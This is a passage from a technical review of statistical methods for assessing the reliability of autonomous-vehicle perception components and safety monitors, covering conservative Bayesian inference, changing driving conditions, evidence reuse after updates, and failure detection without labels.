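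If the assessor can justify a floor only for the sum of the two rates, no amount of testing is enough. The sceptic can then assign the 90% to a monitor that never misses a danger and fails only through false alarms. One miss rules out this monitor, so confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again.

A separate floor for each type avoids this, but each floor needs its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which all the detectors still made errors. Such results support a floor above zero if the sensors, the task and the driving conditions are similar. The exact value of a floor matters less than having a floor. In the last row of the table, floors a thousand times lower would raise the requirement from 4.6 million to 11.5 million.

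### Incomplete logs

The method is guaranteed to be conservative only relative to priors that use the same evidence and the same model of failure. An assessor who ignores failure types may therefore be wrong to believe that the result is cautious, because a more detailed analysis can give less confidence, as the table shows. Popov's criticism of assessments that ignore differences in operating conditions, covered in the next section, rests on the same point.

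If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the lowest confidence for every possible combination and using the smallest result. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This approach is cautious and doesn't require reconstructing the events, but better records could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

Adding false alarms and misses together also hides how well the monitor detects danger. Suppose one decision in 20,000 involves a real danger. A monitor that always allows the manoeuvre raises no false alarms and misses every danger, so its total failure rate is 0.00005, which meets the target of 0.0001. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, an alarm system's effect on risk depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and on how its operators respond.

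Misses should therefore have their own limit, stated as a share of dangerous situations. To show without a prior that the monitor misses at most 1% of them, a tester needs 299 dangerous situations without a miss. Collecting that many in ordinary driving would take about six million decisions, so testers would have to seek out or simulate dangerous situations. Salako and Muhammad say that their method can be extended to such measures, but their examples limit only the sum.

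### Dependence between successive inputs

The calculations so far assume that each decision is an independent draw from the operational profile. This is clearly false for a monitor that makes several decisions a second on the same road. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt the assumption without rejecting it. In their model, the chance of failure depends on whether the previous input caused a failure, and they look for the least favourable form of dependence.

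Suppose a monitor always fails in a certain kind of fog that makes up 0.1% of driving, and the whole test takes place in one spell of weather. The test then has a 99.9% chance of containing no failure, whether it has a hundred inputs or a million. In the earlier example with 90% prior confidence, the assessor might give 1 percentage point of the remaining 10% to this possibility and leave the other 9 with a monitor that fails independently at a rate just above 0.001.

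| Failure-free inputs | Confidence in 0.001, independence certain | Confidence with 1% on the fog case |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | 92% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 38% |

Confidence first rises and then falls, even though the monitor never fails. The least favourable prior gives the good monitor a failure rate of exactly 0.0001, so it would probably have failed several times in 50,000 independent inputs. A test that included only good weather becomes the better explanation for such a long run without failures.

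Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with all three of their Beta priors, for a target of 0.0001 like the one used for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They assigned a 5% probability to positive dependence, where failures cluster, and 5% to negative dependence, where a failure makes another less likely on the next input. Only positive dependence had a noticeable effect.

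Salako and Muhammad ran a similar check on the monitor with a model that also distinguishes false alarms from misses. For each type of error, they used a target of 0.0001, a claimed limit of 0.01 and a floor of one in a billion. The results with and without the independence assumption agreed for longer when the assessor was more confident in both the target and independence. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, confidence eventually fell towards zero.

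The fall in confidence is a useful warning, but its size depends on the prior. If the assessor could justify moving 10 of the 90 percentage points to a failure rate of practically zero, confidence in the fog example would level off at about 91%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results that are consistent with this.

Taking one decision from each of 830 randomly chosen trips, instead of 830 decisions from one trip, greatly reduces the dependence that fog can cause. Neither model covers every kind of dependence. In Salako and Zhao's model, for example, the chance of failure can't vary with the season.

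### Beliefs that nobody holds

Someone could object that the sceptic's priors are absurd. No engineer believes that a failure rate is either exactly 0.0001 or slightly above 0.001. The sceptic also chooses the prior after seeing the results, whereas a prior is meant to describe beliefs held before the test.

Salako and Muhammad reply that nobody is supposed to adopt these beliefs. An assessor could have held them before the test without contradicting the stated evidence, and would then have been justified in doubting the claim afterwards. If the stated evidence cannot rule out that doubt, the claim needs more support.

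The reply is convincing because an assessor who finds the least favourable prior unreasonable can say why and add the reason as a further statement. Suppose the assessor can also justify a 5% probability that the failure rate is above 0.01, for instance because earlier products that missed the target usually missed it badly. The sceptic can then place only 5% just above 0.001, and the number of clean inputs needed falls from 830 to about 210. As the assessor's statements become more complete, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

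## Changing roads and weather: updating the estimate in operation

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the environment. A car in service goes through both when, for example, autumn brings rain and early darkness, the owner moves to another city, or the manufacturer retrains the detector. The assessor therefore has to keep revising the estimate and deciding which old evidence still applies.

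### Updating the mix and the accident rates together

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, treats both the mix of driving conditions and the accident rate in each condition as uncertain. A Dirichlet distribution describes the mix, and each condition has its own Beta distribution for accidents per mile. Each mile driven updates the Dirichlet distribution and the Beta distribution for the condition in which it was driven.

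The following example has two conditions, hard roads and easy roads, and uses deliberately high accident rates. An assessor expects 10% of miles to be on hard roads and gives that belief a prior strength of 100 miles. The expected accident rate per mile is 1% on hard roads, from a Beta(1, 99) prior, and 0.1% on easy roads, from a Beta(1, 999) prior. The car then drives 100 miles without an accident.

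| | Before driving | After 100 easy miles | After 50 easy and 50 hard miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of hard roads | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Accident rate on hard roads | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Accident rate on easy roads | 0.1% | 0.091% | 0.095% |
| Overall accident rate | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.27% |
| Overall rate if half of later miles are hard | 0.550% | 0.545% | 0.381% |

The clean miles on hard roads make the assessor more pessimistic, because hard roads now look three times as common as before. The easy miles lower the overall estimate but provide no evidence about hard roads. If the car later spends half its time on hard roads, the easy miles barely lower the estimate, as the last row shows. In a model with a single accident rate, both cases would be 100 clean miles and would lower the estimate by the same amount.

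Popov's own example has five conditions, with expected accident rates from 0.13% to 0.66% per mile. The assessor first expects 10% of miles to be in the worst condition. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in that condition. The expected share of miles in the worst condition rises to 22.8%, while the expected accident rate there falls from 0.66% to 0.47%. The table gives the confidence that the overall accident rate is below each of two limits.

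| | At most 0.002 per mile | At most 0.003 per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 41% | 82% |
| Popov's model | 36% | 76% |
| Single accident rate, full prior | 56% | 91% |
| Single accident rate, conservative inference | 54% | 93% |

The expected overall rate in Popov's model rises from 0.229% to 0.245%. It would have fallen to 0.195% if the mix of conditions had been what the assessor expected, so the increase is due entirely to the different mix.

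Those weights make sense only if the 500 miles were ordinary driving rather than tests on deliberately chosen roads. The model also treats the miles as independent. If the 500 miles gave only as much information about the mix as 50 independent ones, the expected share of the worst condition would rise to 15% and the overall rate would be 0.215%. The clean driving would then have made the assessor slightly more optimistic.

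Popov also assumes that learning about one condition provides no information about the others. He acknowledges that this is hard to justify, because a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions. He also points out that a single-rate model goes to the opposite extreme, treating an accident-free mile in sunshine as equally good evidence about fog. A realistic model would lie between the two, and someone would have to judge how much evidence from one condition should count towards the others.

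### One estimate for each car

*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) extends the model to cars that share data. Each car estimates its own mix of conditions from the miles it has driven. It estimates the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet's results, which the manufacturer collects and sends back. The mix differs from owner to owner, but cars with the same software should have similar accident rates in the same conditions.

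The example uses the same five cars. Popov publishes the results as curves, but the expected accident rates follow from his inputs:

| | Miles in the worst condition | Rate from own data only | Rate from own mix and fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 7 of 100 | 0.21% | 0.19% |
| Car 3 | 45 of 100 | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| Whole fleet | 127 of 500 | | 0.245% |

If the manufacturer had promised a rate of at most 0.25%, the fleet would meet the promise on average, but Car 3 would not. Popov proposes warning the owners of such cars individually instead of recalling the whole fleet.

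This works only if the cars recognise their conditions reliably. Popov looked for field data to test the method, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough, so all the numbers are invented.

In an appendix, he lets the accident rates in different conditions be correlated. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 doubles the standard deviation of the overall rate before any driving, from 0.0008 to 0.0016. This accounts for the risk that several conditions are bad together. But he still updates each condition separately, so accident-free miles in one condition don't change the estimate for another.

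### The dispute over conservative inference

Popov's main criticism is that a single overall rate hides changes in the mix of conditions, and that conservative Bayesian inference doesn't solve this. In his example, conservative Bayesian inference gives 54% confidence in the limit of 0.002, while his own model gives 36%.

The 54% appears to result from a mistake. Before driving, Popov's assessor has 41% confidence in a rate of at most 0.002 and only 2.8% in a rate of at most 0.001. The calculation gives 54% only if it places the whole 41% at 0.001. A consistent sceptic would place the 41% at exactly 0.002 and the rest just above. Clean driving would then leave the confidence at 41%. That is still more than 36%, so Popov's point holds, but the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 5.

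Salako and Muhammad reply that conservative inference would have been conservative here too if it had taken the conditions into account. This follows from the limits of the guarantee described in the previous section, but they are in effect conceding that, in practice, an assessor who leaves out the conditions gets no warning that the result may be optimistic.

Their remedy for missing failure types is to take the lowest result over all possibilities. This would be of little use for missing conditions, because one possibility is that every recorded mile was easy, in which case the log would provide no evidence about hard roads. The assessor therefore needs a record of the conditions.

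Including them also requires more testing. If the claim concerned hard roads alone, all 830 clean inputs in the previous section's example would have to come from hard roads. Collecting that many would take about 8,300 inputs from ordinary driving if hard roads make up a tenth of it.

Popov also finds conservative inference too harsh after accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence in the limit of 0.002 falls to 0.003% under conservative inference, compared with 34% in his model. Conservative inference allows the assumption that a good car has only one accident in 100,000 miles, which makes two in 500 almost impossible for such a car. An assessor who can justify a higher minimum rate would get a less extreme answer.

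### CUBICS and opinions with explicit uncertainty

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain with strong wind at night. Before deployment, engineers use tests, analyses and expert judgement to argue how reliable a component is in each situation. They express the conclusion as an "opinion" in subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. Results from operation are then used to revise the opinion.

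After r successes and s failures, the three parts of an opinion are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. This share, called the base rate, is the success rate one would assume without any evidence. With a base rate of one half, the expected success rate equals the mean of a Beta distribution updated from a uniform prior. An opinion therefore contains the same information as a Beta distribution, but shows the lack of data as a separate number. To express a design-time argument as an opinion, engineers have to decide how many successes and failures it is equivalent to, which again means choosing a prior strength.

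Herd and colleagues first ran a simulation with two levels each of rain, wind and time of day. This gave eight situations, each with a known failure rate. They started with almost complete uncertainty instead of using design-time arguments. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the expected success rate in every situation had moved close to the true value, and the distributions were wider for rare situations.

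The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give the errors. A situation that makes up 5% of the cycles would have about 250 results, so a failure rate of 10% would have a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The simulation was also an easy test, because the failure rates never changed and the program was always given the correct situation.

A real car may not be able to identify the weather with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to rain, CUBICS counts each success or failure as 0.8 of an observation in clear weather and 0.2 of one in rain. This ignores that a failure is evidence about the weather. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of inputs in clear weather and 20% in rain. By Bayes' rule, there is then an 83% chance that a given failure happened in rain. If the car always reports the same 80% and 20%, and these match how often each kind of weather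 occurs, CUBICS will eventually estimate a failure rate of 4.8% for both.

Herd and colleagues also tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
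| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog, which engineers could respond to by collecting more foggy images or restricting use in fog.

When Herd and colleagues combine all the situations, they get the same 65.3% with about 21 times as much uncertainty as in the first row. They consider the pooled figure overconfident. But the situation weights come from the same images as the detection results, so the weighted sum equals the pooled proportion. If the detections are independent, both have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The extra uncertainty comes from the way subjective logic combines opinions.

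Estimates for rare situations are sensitive to labelling errors. If 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, they would outnumber the genuine ones by almost two to one. The expected share of people found would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. By Herd and colleagues' own formula, the estimate becomes both too optimistic and more certain, although they conclude that such errors don't lead to overconfidence.

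### A safety barrier for taxiing aircraft

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses a simpler update for a single safety barrier, a safeguard that stops a hazard from turning into an accident. In its example, a neural network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. If something obscures the markings, the barrier should disengage the network before the aircraft leaves the runway.

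The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives a Beta(24, 8) prior with a mean of 0.75. In service, operators delay the disengagement to get aircraft off the runway faster, and the barrier fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The posterior is Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714. Denney and Pai also raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or by 49%. Most of the increase comes from the revised belief about marking conditions rather than from the barrier's performance. The official risk category remains "low", so it doesn't show the increase.

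The two updates are inconsistent, because the barrier update counts ten occasions when the barrier had to act, while the markings update counts only four when the markings were obscured. If the markings were obscured four times, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and the risk from obscured markings rises by 78%. If they were obscured all ten times, the risk more than doubles.

Denney and Pai set an alarm threshold of more than two failures in ten operations. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would trigger the alarm in 47% of sets of ten operations. An alarm after so few operations is a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the barrier has become worse.

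"Practical drift" is a gradual loosening of safety measures, as distinct from a change in the environment. Updating the estimate of a safety barrier's success rate can reveal practical drift, while a change in the environment shows up in the frequency of events such as obscured markings.

### Detecting a change in the profile

Comparing a fleet's recent mix of driving conditions with the mix its engineers assumed at release can reveal a change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes this comparison using the total variation distance. New routes, schedules or seasons can change the mix without affecting performance in any one condition, and a monitor that checks only sensor statistics may not detect the change. In one example, a fleet's success rate drops below its 95% target although its control software and hardware have not changed. If the fleet enters a condition with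 no test results, the paper calls for a review of both the evidence and the operating domain.

In Popov's example, the distance between the expected mix and the mix in the 500 recorded miles is 0.33. That is about ten times what chance would typically produce if the expected mix were exact and the miles independent. If the mix has changed, the updated share of 22.8% for the worst condition blends the old 10% with the 25.4% in the new miles. A Dirichlet update assumes one fixed mix, so an engineer who detects a change should start a new count.

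Failure rates can also change over time, for example as a lens ages. CUBICS never discounts old results, which Herd and colleagues list as a limitation. If a detector fails on 1% of its first 10,000 inputs and 3% of the next 1,000, weighting all results equally gives an estimated failure rate of 1.2%. Multiplying all earlier counts by 0.999 at each new input raises the estimate to 2.3%. But the discounted record never holds more evidence than about 1,000 inputs would provide, which is too little to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

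Many changes in the mix of driving conditions don't affect safety. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes a test that raises an alarm only when a change makes the current decision inadequate, whereas ordinary change detection reacts to any shift. The equivalent test for a detector recalculates the overall failure rate with the new mix and compares it with the limit. If half of all driving shifts from one condition to another with the same failure rate, the distance between the old and new mixes is 0.5, but the overall failure rate stays the same. If dense fog increases from 0.1% to 2% of driving and the detector fails half the time in it, the distance is only 0.019, but the overall failure rate rises by nearly a percentage point.

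The images can also change within a condition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a changed camera angle, which makes objects appear in orientations missing from the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues list several warning signs, including falling confidence scores and a growing distance between the network's internal features for new images and for reference images. These signs indicate a change but don't measure its effect on the failure rate.

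*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) presents a monitor meant to predict that effect. It estimates a fixed detector's true-positive and false-positive rates under the current conditions, for every confidence threshold. The monitor must learn from conditions where the correct answers are known, so its estimate is less trustworthy for a disturbance unlike any of them.

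### Old evidence after a change of season or software

When conditions change, assessors often either keep all the old evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative inference to give the old evidence partial weight. In its example, a car has driven through the winter without a failure and will now be driven in summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 summer ones towards showing that the summer failure rate is at most 0.001.

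Winter evidence counts for little in summer because the method uses only a general belief that summer is no worse than winter. An assessor with separate results for each condition could reweight them for summer and keep much more of the evidence. The belief also applies in only one direction, so a summer without failures provides little evidence about winter.

Software updates need different treatment, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work. Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change, which can express partial confidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one. If the assessor can't justify such a link between the two failure rates, they have to discard the old version's failure counts. They can still keep the counts of driving conditions unless the update changes when people use the system, for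 example by letting an assistant that worked only in traffic jams also work at motorway speed.

Keeping too much old data can make the estimate too high. Denney and Pai combine ten taxi operations with earlier flight tests of a barrier, although the operators changed the barrier in between. If the flight tests no longer apply, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, instead of 71%.

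Recorded images are worth keeping even when a perception component's old results are no longer useful. Engineers can run the new version on stored, labelled images and measure its failure rate in each condition again, provided they didn't use those images for retraining. This is harder for software that steers or brakes, because a different decision would have changed what the car recorded afterwards.

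### Recognising failures without labels

All these updates require someone to know when the component has failed. CUBICS can use a component in "shadow mode", where it processes live data without influencing the car. Its failures are then harmless, but someone still has to identify them.

Later observations can often show what the correct output would have been. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, it can trace the pedestrian's path back through the recording and find the earlier frames in which the detector missed them. Salako and Muhammad cite a study by Farid and colleagues that compared predictions of other road users' movements with what those road users then did. In an American field trial of connected vehicles, analysts used video and sensor recordings to identify valid, false and missed alerts.

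The checks still miss any object that no sensor detects. If they recognise only half of all failures, the estimated failure rate will be half the true one.

Two separate checks can give a rough estimate of how many failures neither has found. Suppose a comparison with the laser scanner finds 40 objects that the perception component missed, a comparison with later frames finds 30, and 20 objects appear on both lists. The second check found half of the 40 objects on the first list, which suggests that it finds about half of all the objects the component missed. Its 30 objects would then imply a total of about 60. The two checks together found 50, leaving about 10 undetected. This estimate assumes that the checks fail independently. In dense fog they may both miss the same objects, so the true number could be much higher, and people would have to label a random sample of foggy images to find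 out.
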